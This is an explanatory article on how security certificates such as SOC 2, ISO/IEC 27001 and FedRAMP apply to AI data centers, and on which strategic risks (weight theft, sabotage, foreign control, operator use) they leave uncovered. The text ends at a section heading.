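# Security certification of AI data centers, and whether it covers strategic risk

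## What a security certificate is, and what strategic risk means for an AI data center

A security certificate is a statement from an independent body that some part of an organization meets a written standard for protecting information. Companies that run computers for others have held such certificates for years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes certification as a useful way to add credibility, and some industries require it by law or contract. AI data centers, which mainly train or run AI models on large numbers of specialized chips, come under the same schemes, although those schemes were designed with ordinary cloud and government computing in mind.

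An AI data center can pass every audit and still contain something that changes the balance of power between states. The auditor has established only that the systems inside an agreed boundary met an agreed list of requirements at the time of the check. Whether that result is much use for judging the strategic risk depends on which harms the list was written to prevent.

### How assurance works

Security certification starts with written requirements, which must exist before the audit begins. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, defines a specified requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated". An expectation that nobody wrote down, for example that a foreign intelligence service should be unable to copy the model, does not affect the result. In security, a control is a single requirement that an assessor can check, such as logging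 every administrator's actions. A baseline is the set of controls that a scheme demands at a given level, and an overlay is a document that adds to or adjusts a baseline for one kind of system. US government schemes take most of their controls from SP 800-53, a large catalog from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The operator then sets the scope, meaning the systems, sites and people that the assessment covers. The scope can be narrow. For example, OneTrust, a compliance software company, has a SOC 2 report, the kind that American accountants write about a service company's controls. It covers only the company's Certification Automation system, and only from May 1, 2025 to April 30, 2026. An AI developer could likewise commission a report on its customer-facing chat service and leave out its training cluster.

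Next, an assessor collects evidence by sampling records, running tests and inspecting directly. The company under assessment often chooses and pays the assessor. ISO/IEC sort assessors by their relation to what they examine. First-party work is done by the organization itself, second-party work by someone with a user's interest in the result, such as a customer, and third-party work by someone independent who has no such interest. An outside consultant who acts for the company and under its control still counts as first-party. Because the test is control, an assessor can take the company's fee and still be a third party.

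Finally, someone reviews the evidence, decides, and issues a statement. Repeat checks keep the statement valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. The statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

The terms for this last step are often confused. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, attestation is the general term for issuing a statement that requirements have been met. Certification is attestation by a third party. Accreditation is a third party's finding that a certifier is competent and impartial. Accountants use attestation more narrowly, for an auditor's signed opinion such as the one on OneTrust's system.

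A company cannot certify itself, as the International Accreditation Forum, then the world association of accreditors, pointed out in *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017). But a certifier can work without accreditation, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, which recommends following the relevant standard for certifiers either way. Two certificates against the same standard may therefore differ in whether the certifier was accredited.

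Authorization to operate is different because it is a decision to accept risk. NIST's glossary entry *authorization to operate* describes a senior federal official who permits a system to run and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and "the Nation". The official can authorize a system despite knowing it has defects. NIST notes that older US government documents call this decision accreditation. An "accredited" system in those documents is therefore one whose risk a manager has accepted, whereas in ISO/IEC's sense only an assessing body can be accredited. People speaking loosely call all of these certification.

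The reference to the Nation matters because it means the official is supposed to look beyond the agency's own losses. But the official accepts risk based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls, and makes this decision only when a federal body is going to use the system.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Most security standards rest on three properties: confidentiality, integrity, and availability. The U.S. Code includes all three in its definition of information security, which is protection against "unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction". Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that those who need it can reach it in time. At an AI data center, an intruder who copies a model breaches confidentiality,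 one who adds doctored examples to the training data breaches integrity, and one who shuts down the cooling during a training run breaches availability.

The definition depends on the word "unauthorized". Whoever owns or runs a system normally decides what is authorized, so a standard built on this definition measures the ways the system can fail its owner. All three properties can hold fully even if the owner uses the system against somebody else. Good security even helps the owner do this, since it makes the system more dependable for whatever the owner intends.

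The same statute contains a partial exception. It counts a violation of law or of "acceptable use policies" as a security incident, so it covers some misuse. But an organization generally writes its own acceptable use policy, and the reference to law only helps where another law already forbids the conduct.

An owner-centered standard still serves the state when both want to keep a thief out, but the two have different amounts at stake. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, notes that the numbers making up a trained model represent billions of dollars of training investment and could enable significant harm in the wrong hands. A company has a strong reason to protect its investment, but much less reason to pay for protection against harm that would fall on everyone else. The agenda also warns that methods borrowed from ordinary software may not be enough to protect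 such an asset.

### What an AI data center contains, and why states care

NIST's own draft study of these facilities, by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describes racks packed with accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic of AI. Very fast links join the chips within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks, so that tens of thousands of chips can work as one machine. The research group behind Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest site it tracks, which Anthropic and Amazon have at New Carlisle, had about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware in November 2026. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. (Epoch AI expects such estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time.)

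Training adjusts a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Whoever copies the weights can run the model. At the scale of an AI data center, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save frequent checkpoints, copies of the weights and the training state from which the run can resume. Each retained checkpoint is another copy of the weights to guard, and the enormous data flows that are normal in these facilities make monitoring hard.

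Governments have begun to concern themselves with what AI data centers produce. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, the announcement of a workshop in July 2026, describes AI breakthroughs as "reshaping the global balance of power". Events in cryptography later that year are better evidence, since NIST was promoting its own workshop and may not have been impartial.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already reported the findings to the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had issued an advisory on December 2. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency as writing that the discoveries, together with existing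 concerns about quantum computers, present a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that officials saw no immediate threat. The companies took the same view.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the labs had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, a large enough AI data center could be used to break encryption, whatever its owner built it for. The article also reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause this work. The NSA has since disputed reports of such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

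### Four kinds of strategic risk

Strategic risk is the chance that an AI data center, or what it produces, changes the balance of power between states or within one. There are four kinds of strategic risk, and a certification scheme may cover one thoroughly but leave out the rest.

Theft risk is the chance that a rival copies weights, methods or chips. In the cryptography episode, VandeHei reported a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the labs' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it also cited research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim may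 not notice the theft, and one who does may keep quiet.

Sabotage risk is the chance that a rival corrupts, disables or physically attacks the facility. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, in what *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes as a deliberate attack. Wreckage from a downed drone damaged a third data center, in Bahrain, and regional outages followed. Iran later threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates but did not do so. A rival could also tamper with a model by poisoning its training run, and the operator might not discover this for some time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data center security standards for AI* lists such poisoning among the events with national security implications.

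Foreign-control risk comes from another state's ownership, law or influence over the facility. Suppose a government runs its tax office and border checks on a model hosted in a neighboring country, and during a dispute the neighbor orders the operator to suspend the service. The government loses the service without any security breach. Clancy and Naugle raise the same concern with an analogy to air power, in which a country that flies from another nation's airfield may lose access to it. This argument is structural and has less evidence behind it than the drone strikes provide for sabotage risk, but the dependence it describes is easy to see.

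Use risk is the chance that the facility's rightful operator shifts the balance of power, even when nobody steals or breaks anything. The cryptographic discoveries are the clearest case so far. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own companies' models, as they were entitled to, and gained knowledge relevant to other people's secrets around the world. By their own account, the companies then restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods unpublished. Another operator might have sold the same findings, or used them against competitors or officials in its own country, without any security control failing.

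Theft, sabotage and foreign control all involve an outsider, such as a rival, an attacker or another government. This includes cases where an employee copies weights for a foreign intelligence service, because the employee is acting for an outsider without the operator's permission. Use risk comes from the operator itself, which also sets the scope of the certification, hires the assessor and receives the certificate.

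This split does not quite match the line between authorized and unauthorized acts, which matters for foreign control. A foreign shareholder who votes to replace the management, or a foreign court that orders the operator to hand over data, may be acting with full legal authority. Controls against unauthorized access apply directly to theft and much sabotage, but they stop a foreign owner only from exceeding the owner's rights, and they do not address use risk.

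### An example site

A made-up facility helps in comparing schemes. It is a training site in private ownership, with a single tenant and no government customer, and it holds a finished model of one trillion parameters, a parameter being one learned number. The site stores each parameter in two bytes, the size of the 16-bit number formats that Guo and Tomlinson list among those in common use. The file of weights is therefore

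1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

A single portable drive can hold that much. Transferring the file out of the building would take about four and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An 8-bit format would halve its size. A full checkpoint would be larger because it includes the training state as well as the weights.

The site's other features limit who has standing to examine it. Data centers usually get a certificate because many customers ask for one, but this site has only one tenant. Because it has no government customer, there is also no federal official to accept the risk on the Nation's behalf. Nor is the site a "national security system" under the U.S. Code. That category includes systems for cryptologic work related to national security, but only if a federal agency, or someone acting on its behalf, uses or operates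 them. The site would fall outside the definition even if the tenant's researchers, on their own initiative, found a way to break a widely used cipher there.

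## SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the commercial certificates

Customers who want evidence of a data center's security usually ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Both schemes let one company trust another with its information. They did not begin as defenses against foreign governments, which explains much of what they leave out.

### How SOC 2 grew out of financial auditing

When a health insurer outsources its claims processing, the insurer's auditor still has to check the cost of those claims in the insurer's accounts. The auditor could visit the claims processor and test its controls, but a processor with many clients would then receive visits from many auditors, as Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) explains. Statement on Auditing Standards no. 70 (SAS 70), an American standard dating from 1992, let the processor instead hire one accountant and give the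 resulting report to every client's auditor.

SAS 70 concerned only controls that affect financial statements, but data centers and cloud companies began using SAS 70 reports to reassure prospective customers, who worried mostly about security. *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, describes large companies posting the reports on their websites as a "seal of approval". Under the rules, the audited company's management chose which controls to test and the auditor could not, so a report could miss something critical. Some companies called themselves "SAS 70 certified", though no such certification existed.

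The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which writes these rules, then separated the two uses. A new standard, SSAE 16, applied to the financial reports, now called SOC 1, for periods ending on or after June 15, 2011. Reports on security and related matters became SOC 2, which accountants prepare under a different attestation standard (*Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting*, Journal of Accountancy, 2011).

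SOC 2 examinations use the 2017 Trust Services Criteria. The AICPA revised the document's explanatory notes, known as points of focus, in 2022, but *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023) confirms that the criteria themselves did not change.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked over a period, and describes each test and its result. If the control is logging every administrator's actions, the accountant in a Type 1 examination checks that the logging exists and would be adequate if it worked. In a Type 2 examination, the accountant also tests whether it worked, for example by sampling logs from the past six months.

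The criteria fall into five categories, of which security is in effect compulsory and the other four are optional. An accountant may technically report on any one category alone, but all five include a set of common criteria, which make up the whole of the security category. CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* counts 33 common criteria out of 61 in total, which leaves 28 for the optional categories.

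| Category | Extra criteria | What it could cover at the example site |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 0 | Who can enter the building or reach the file of weights |
| Availability | 3 | Backup power and recovery after an outage |
| Processing integrity | 5 | Whether training jobs run completely and without tampering |
| Confidentiality | 2 | Treating the weights as confidential and destroying old copies |
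| Privacy | 18 | Personal information in the training data |

Of the 28 extra criteria, 18 cover privacy and only two cover confidentiality, the category closest to the protection of weights. The difference in coverage is smaller than the difference in counts, because the common criteria include the rules on access. The emphasis on privacy still reflects what customers of ordinary cloud services worry about.

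The criteria describe outcomes, and the company chooses the controls. AICPA (2022) set out the steps in a letter to the US securities regulator. The company identifies its objectives and what threatens them, judges how likely and serious each threat is, and designs controls to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The accountant then assesses the result.

One criterion requires a company to restrict physical access to places such as data centers "to authorized personnel to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives are the company's commitments to its customers and what the system must do to keep those commitments and comply with the law. If the operator of the example site has promised its tenant only a locked building with cameras and guards, the accountant checks the access controls against that promise. If the tenant had demanded protection against a foreign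 intelligence service, and the operator had agreed, the examination would in principle cover that too. SOC 2 can therefore address theft by a state, but only if a contract or law requires protection against it.

### From BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of work that the UK trade department and leading private companies began in 1992, according to O'Reilly's *ISO 27001*. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the first result, *BS 7799-1:1995*, on February 15, 1995. It was a code of practice, meaning a set of recommendations, and BSI intended it partly to give organizations confidence in their dealings with one another. A company that followed the code could invite an independent inspection, but it could not at first be formally certified because no accreditation scheme existed.

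The firm requirements needed for certification came in a second part of the standard, which Packt's *ISO 27001’s origin* dates to 1999. The code of practice became an international standard in December 2000. According to Teneau's *ISO 27001* (2018), ISO adopted an improved version of the requirements in 2005 as ISO/IEC 27001. The current edition dates from October 25, 2022. BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024) put the total at more than 500,000 certified organizations in over 91 countries.

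An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers an information security management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines that an organization uses to find and handle its risks. ISO/IEC (2022) describes the requirements as applicable to organizations of any type or size. A company that claims to conform cannot leave out any of clauses 4 to 10, which cover matters such as leadership, planning and internal review, but it has much more freedom over individual security controls.

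Under ISO/IEC 27001, the company sets the scope of its management system, assesses the risks within that scope, and decides what to do about each risk above a threshold it sets itself. It then compares its chosen controls with the 93 listed in an annex to the standard. It writes a statement of applicability that lists the controls it needs, why it needs them, and whether they are in place. The statement must also justify leaving out any control in the annex. A company that writes all its own software, for instance, could omit the control on outsourced development. An outside certifier audits the system, normally returns every year, and repeats the full audit after three years.

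Much depends on whose losses the company counts. Suppose the tenant of the example site scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, multiplies the two, and acts on any result of 10 or more. (The standard does not prescribe this method, but it is a common one.) The tenant gives theft of the weights by a foreign state a likelihood of 2. It believes the theft would hurt the business badly without destroying it, so the impact is 4:

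2 × 4 = 8, which is below the threshold, so the tenant accepts the risk.

If the tenant also counted the harm to its country, it might raise the impact to 5:

2 × 5 = 10, which reaches the threshold, so the tenant must act.

Both assessments could pass an audit, because the certifier checks that the company has a consistent method and follows it. The standard does not require the company to count harm to the nation.

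### What scope does to the meaning of a certificate

Suppose the tenant also sells access to its model through a customer portal, which runs in a commercial cloud elsewhere. Business customers ask for a SOC 2 report, so the tenant commissions a Type 2 report on the portal. The accountant samples access records, checks that departing employees lost their accounts, and finds nothing wrong. The report is accurate and useful to those customers, who want to know whether their own prompts and files are safe.

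The portal needs a copy of the weights to answer questions, and the audit's scope may well include that copy. But the accountant never visited the training site, which holds the original 2-terabyte file and perhaps ten retained checkpoints. A thief needs only one copy, so protecting the portal's copy carefully does little to reduce the risk of theft if the others are easier to reach.

A data center's operator could obtain an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the building's guards, doors, cameras and power but excludes the tenant's machines. The tenant's SOC 2 report could exclude the controls that the operator runs, because the rules let a company carve out its suppliers' controls as long as the report discloses it. Someone who saw both documents could reasonably believe that the whole site had passed, even though nobody had examined the network inside the cluster or the accounts of the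 researchers who use it.

By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also advertised SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates to business customers. OpenAI described its SOC 2 coverage by product, naming its API and the business versions of ChatGPT. An outsider cannot tell from a list of products whether the machines that trained the models are in scope. Finding out requires the system description in the full report, which companies normally share only with customers and others who have agreed to restrictions on its use.

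This kind of gap also occurs outside AI. In *Compliance Is the Enemy of Security*, Trent (2026) complains that security teams spend weeks collecting screenshots and policy excerpts for audits while an unpatched application outside the formal scope stays open to attack. The opinion piece offers no measurements, but the incentive it describes is plausible, since fixing the application would not improve the audit result.

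### Ratings for the building itself

Data centers can also earn ratings for how reliably the building keeps running. The best known come from the Uptime Institute, which grades power and cooling in four tiers. A Tier I site has basic capacity, and a Tier II site adds some spare components. At Tier III, staff can take any part of the power or cooling system offline for planned maintenance without shutting down the computers. At Tier IV, the computers also keep running if any one part fails unexpectedly.

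TIA-942, a standard from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, also has four levels. It covers more of the building, including cabling, construction, fire protection and physical security, but both ratings mostly measure continuity of service.

A training site may need such continuity less than a bank does. If the example site saves a checkpoint every hour and loses power, the tenant loses at most an hour of training plus the time to restart. An operator could therefore sensibly choose a low tier and spend the savings on chips, and the low rating would not indicate how well it protects the weights. A high rating is also weak evidence that a site would withstand a deliberate attack. Spare generators help when one breaks down, but an attacker can target all of them, and the drone strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates hit more than one facility on the same day.

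### Who pays the auditor

In both commercial schemes, the company under examination chooses and pays the examiner. An accountant who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor, and the customers who rely on the report will probably never know. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) argues that the SOC 2 market is repeating the mistakes that led the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to collapse after the Enron scandal. This is a press release from a company with a stake in the market, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But the conflict of interest is real, and it also exists in financial auditing.

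SOC 2 has some safeguards. Examiners must be licensed accountants, who can lose their licenses for breaking professional rules. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, an accountant who designs or installs a client's systems may no longer be independent enough to examine them. A Type 2 report also lists the tests and their results, so an attentive customer can notice if the accountant did very little. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives customers less detail to check, so the certifier's own accreditation matters more.

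In 2026, accusations against Delve, a startup founded in 2023, tested confidence in the market. Delve sold software that used AI agents to collect evidence and write reports, and promised to cut compliance work from weeks or months to days. In January it claimed more than 1,000 customers in over 50 countries, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. An anonymous writer who claimed to work at a former client then published a post accusing Delve of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they complied with privacy and security rules. Delve called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims, according to The American Bazaar.

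Further accusations followed, including that Delve skipped key requirements and generated reports automatically. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it (UDLAP, *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*). None of this proves fraud, since the original source is anonymous, Delve disputes the account, and a backer may leave just to avoid bad publicity. Still, the dispute shows that such a scheme could fail if software drafts the evidence and an accountant signs without testing it, because the customer would get a document that looks the same as one based on careful work.

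### What the certificates do well, and the four risks

These schemes should be judged at least partly on their purpose, which is to let customers trust suppliers without inspecting each one. They do this cheaply, since a cloud company with 200 customers can commission one examination instead of hosting 200. Demand seems to be growing. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reports that business buyers increasingly rely on SOC 2 audits when they evaluate suppliers. Even Trent concedes that audits force companies to assign responsibility and keep up basic precautions.

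The cost argument is weaker at the example site, which has one tenant. That tenant can afford to send its own inspectors and can probably negotiate from a strong position. If it relies on the operator's certificate instead, it saves a little money but gives up the chance to check for the threats that concern it most.

The schemes help most against theft. Both lead companies to limit access, remove old accounts and watch for intruders, which stops many ordinary attackers and may slow a foreign intelligence service. But neither scheme defines a level of attacker that every certified company must be able to withstand, so two companies with the same certificate can have very different chances of keeping out a capable state.

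SOC 2 partly covers sabotage. Its common criteria include preventing unauthorized changes, which is relevant to poisoned training data, and the optional availability and processing integrity categories extend that coverage. However, the AICPA notes that the availability category does not in itself set a minimum level of performance. An operator that promised its tenant little could meet the criteria and still be out of service for a long time after an attack.

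SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 barely address foreign control. The SOC 2 criteria call for a board of directors independent of management, but they do not restrict who may own the company or which government may give it orders. A company wholly owned by a foreign government could earn both certificates. A SOC 2 system must also comply with applicable law, so if that law is foreign, obeying a foreign court's demand for data could even count in the company's favor.

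Both schemes mostly leave out use risk, because management sets the objectives that the examiner tests against. SOC 2 comes closest to covering it in its criterion on integrity and ethical values, which involves written standards of conduct, and in a point of focus on whistle-blower hotlines. A researcher at the example site who saw the tenant using its model to break into a competitor's systems could report it on such a hotline. But the company writes its own standards of conduct, the points of focus are optional, and the report would go to the company.

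## FedRAMP, the US government's cloud certification

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for US federal agencies. It exists to protect the information that agencies put into those services, which does not include most of what a rival would want from an AI data center. It still looks like a better candidate for covering strategic risk than the commercial certificates, because a government office reviews the evidence and the NIST guidance behind the program mentions harm to the nation.

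### From FISMA to a shared review

The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) made agencies responsible for protecting their information, including information that contractors hold for them, and required NIST to write the standards. The first two were Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) 199 and 200 (NIST, 2006). FIPS 199, issued in February 2004, requires agencies to rate each of their systems as low, moderate or high impact. FIPS 200 sets minimum security requirements, which agencies must meet with controls from the SP 800-53 catalog (NIST, 2006).

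SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families, such as access control, training and audit. A system's rating determines its baseline, which NIST intended as a starting point for agencies to adjust. Many controls contain a blank to fill in. The control on unsuccessful logon attempts, for instance, requires a limit but leaves the number open.

In 2011 the Obama administration's "Cloud First" policy required agencies to use cloud services wherever secure, reliable and cost-effective ones existed. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently, according to ProPublica, an investigative news organization. In a December 2011 memo, the White House budget office set up FedRAMP to vet each service once, so that other agencies could reuse the result.

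Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, and the White House told it to speed up in a 2024 memo. The General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, announced a reform called 20x in March 2025, according to a FedRAMP (2026) timeline. The older process, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of SP 800-53, relies mostly on documented plans, whereas 20x relies mostly on measured results. In a transition notice, FedRAMP (2026) set June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

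### How an agency rates the possible harm

FIPS 199, NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), rates information and systems by the harm a security failure could cause. The potential impact is high if the failure could have "a severe or catastrophic adverse effect on organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals", such as major financial loss, loss of life, or an agency becoming unable to perform one of its primary functions. It is moderate if the effect could be "serious" and low if it could be "limited".

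The agency rates each type of information for confidentiality, integrity and availability:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

SC stands for security category. If a system holds several types of information, the agency takes the highest rating for each of the three properties. Under FIPS 200, the highest of those three ratings becomes the system's overall level, which determines the baseline.

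NIST gives the example of a computer system that controls the power supply to a large military installation. Its sensor readings do not need to be secret, but false or missing readings could be disastrous, so they rate high on integrity and availability. The system also holds routine administrative records, which rate low on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The system takes the higher rating for each property, so it rates low on confidentiality and high on the other two. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate because details of the system could help an attacker, but the overall level is high either way. The example also covers a kind of sabotage risk, since an enemy could well want to cut power to a base.

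The same method can be tried on the 2-terabyte file of weights from the example site. FIPS 199 does not apply to that site as described, because it has no government customer. Suppose, however, that the Department of Agriculture starts paying for access to the model and uses it to summarize crop reports. An official might rate the weights as follows:

- Confidentiality is low. If a thief copied the file, the department would lose nothing it owned and could keep using the model.
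- Integrity is moderate. Someone who tampered with the weights could introduce errors into forecasts that farmers and traders rely on.
- Availability is low. If the model went offline, staff could write the summaries themselves.

SC weights = {(confidentiality, LOW), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

Overall level = highest of (LOW, MODERATE, LOW) = MODERATE

These ratings cover only harm to the department, but NIST's guidance also calls for agencies to consider harm to the nation. FIPS 199 directs agencies to apply its definitions in the context of "the overall national interest". The explanatory text for the SP 800-53 control on categorization, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, directs them to consider "potential national-level adverse impacts". NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* includes risks to "the Nation" among the risks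 agencies should manage.

An official who took this guidance seriously could reason that a foreign state might use stolen weights to attack American power grids or develop weapons. That would raise confidentiality to high:

Overall level = highest of (HIGH, MODERATE, LOW) = HIGH

If harm to the nation is counted, the department would therefore start from a stricter baseline. The level also matters outside FedRAMP. The Defense Department bases its own cloud levels on FedRAMP's, and US export rules make FedRAMP High a condition for some data centers abroad.

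The result would be the same if the government had paid to train the model. Theft would then destroy much of the value of a very expensive asset, and that financial loss alone would make the confidentiality rating high, the top rating in FIPS 199. An emergency dispatch system whose failure could kill one person gets the same overall level as a model whose theft could affect the outcome of a war, and both start from the same controls. An agency can add more controls, and an older edition of SP 800-53, in its section *1.4 organizational responsibilities*, has agencies use threat information to guide the final selection, but someone still has to decide that the extra controls are worth the cost.

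In the rental case, the official would probably rate only the crop reports and the department's own system, not the weights. FIPS 199 covers federal information and federal information systems, and FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that a commercial cloud service is not usually a federal information system, even when an agency uses it as a component of one. The weights would still belong to the supplier, and protecting them would mostly be the supplier's concern.

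FIPS 199 also excludes classified information and national security systems. If the government considered the weights important enough to classify, it would protect them under other rules.

The formula also omits use risk, since it rates only the harm from a security failure. If the department used a well-protected model to monitor its political critics, no rating would rise.

### The Consolidated Rules of 2026

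FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules, released on June 24, 2026, sort certificates into Classes A to D, which loosely correspond to the older low, moderate and high labels, with Class A as a new entry level. FedRAMP warns that the classes describe how much evidence a provider has committed to supplying, not how secure its service is. Some companies with excellent security choose a low class because a higher one costs more to maintain. An agency is still supposed to rate its own system under FIPS 199 and then judge whether the service is suitable.

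The main requirements for a 20x certificate, as set out by FedRAMP (2026), are:

| Class | Usually adequate for | New independent assessment | Automated checks per indicator | Record of past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots and very low-risk uses | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| B | Most low-impact systems | Required | At least 1, recommended | Recommended |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Required | At least 2 | 6 months |
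| D | Most unclassified systems | Required | At least 4 | 18 months |

The indicators are security outcomes that a provider has to demonstrate, such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. To check network traffic, a provider could run one program that compares the firewall settings with an approved list, and a second that attempts a forbidden connection and confirms that it fails. Together these could satisfy Class C for that indicator. Class D would need at least two more. (A new service that lacks the required history can promise to build it up.)

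Repeated automatic checks improve on sampling old records once a year because they can catch a mistake soon after someone makes it. FedRAMP also forbids providers from using generative AI output as a factual record of a system's state, which seems wise after the accusations against Delve. However, the automatic checks detect only the failures that someone anticipated, so they may miss a researcher who has permission to read the weights and copies them onto a portable drive.

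Class A connects FedRAMP to the commercial schemes because a provider can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report completed in the past 12 months. The provider must also meet some of FedRAMP's own rules, including seven of the indicators, and FedRAMP tells applicants that just writing "see SOC 2 report" is not particularly helpful. The provider does not have to hire a FedRAMP-recognized assessor before applying. This makes Class A cheap to obtain, but it has the same weaknesses as the SOC 2 report, including the company's freedom to set its own objectives. FedRAMP limits the risk by reserving Class A for pilots of negligible or low risk and not accepting outside certificates for the higher classes.

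A provider can apply directly to FedRAMP (the program path) or first find an agency willing to sponsor it (the agency path). On the agency path, an official at the sponsoring agency signs an authorization to operate, which FedRAMP then reviews along with the evidence. This path exists only for Rev5, so under the current timetable it will close to newcomers in June 2027. Other agencies must still decide for themselves whether to authorize a certified service, because FedRAMP's certificate supplies evidence for an authorization but does not replace it.

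The reform also gives providers more discretion, which moves FedRAMP closer to SOC 2. FedRAMP itself used to fill in most of the blanks in SP 800-53, but the 2026 rules leave the large majority to the provider. FedRAMP's reason is that providers treated its minimums as targets. If it required a task every 30 days, providers aimed for 30 days even if their commercial service did the task daily. This is a good argument for the best providers, but a weaker one could now choose 60 days and document it honestly, and an agency would have to notice and object.

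### Which AI services hold certificates, and what the certificates cover

In August 2025 FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services, and it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list on September 2. By early November 2026, several AI products were certified. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that the AI search company Perplexity had become the first to earn Class C under the complete 20x rules. Its certificate allows the GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its enterprise product and API. ChatGPT had a Class C certificate from the pilot phase, and Google's Gemini for Government had a Class B certificate from the pilot. Anthropic had started the process for a product but had not finished.

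FedRAMP certifies a "cloud service offering" rather than a whole company. FedRAMP (2026) defines an offering as a specific, packaged product or service that a provider supplies to customers. The program is mainly concerned with federal customer data, meaning whatever agencies and their users upload, store or otherwise supply for the service to process. The assessment therefore concentrates on the servers that handle agencies' documents and questions, and the systems that could affect them.

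A laboratory's training cluster normally falls outside that boundary. If the example site's tenant sold a chat service to the Department of Agriculture, assessors would examine the copy of the model that answers the department's questions. Like the accountant who examined the customer portal, they would have little reason to visit the training site. Sabotage risk is a reasonable argument for including the cluster, because an attacker who poisoned the model there could corrupt the answers agencies receive. But assessors would then have to trace the model back through months of training, which FedRAMP's definitions do not clearly require.

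Models that a laboratory keeps for internal use are even further outside FedRAMP's scope, because there is no cloud offering to certify. This matters because a laboratory's strongest models are often unreleased. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 were unreleased at the time, so a FedRAMP certificate for either company's public products would not have covered that work. Some people have proposed extending FedRAMP to AI developers' own systems for this reason.

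Even within scope, stolen weights may not count for much. FedRAMP makes providers report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. The weights are not federal customer data. An outside intruder who reached them on a production server would probably have endangered agencies' documents too, so the provider would have to report the break-in. An employee who had legitimate access to the weights, and copied only those, might cause no reportable incident under FedRAMP's definition. (Other laws or contracts could still require a report.)

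FedRAMP also deals mostly with software that runs on somebody else's hardware. In a May 2026 preview of its new rules, FedRAMP said 20x was not available to providers that run their own infrastructure, and the Class D pilot it proposed in October is for cloud-hosted services. On those terms, a company that builds its own AI data center and sells services directly from it would need the older Rev5 process. Rev5 does examine buildings, since SP 800-53 includes a family of physical controls. But when a product runs in a rented cloud, its provider can usually rely on the cloud company's certificate for the building.

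This narrow scope is reasonable for ordinary government work. An official who wants to know whether crop reports will stay private does not need an inspection of every building where the supplier does research. But a supplier's FedRAMP certification does not show that its research laboratory is secure.

### Microsoft's GCC High

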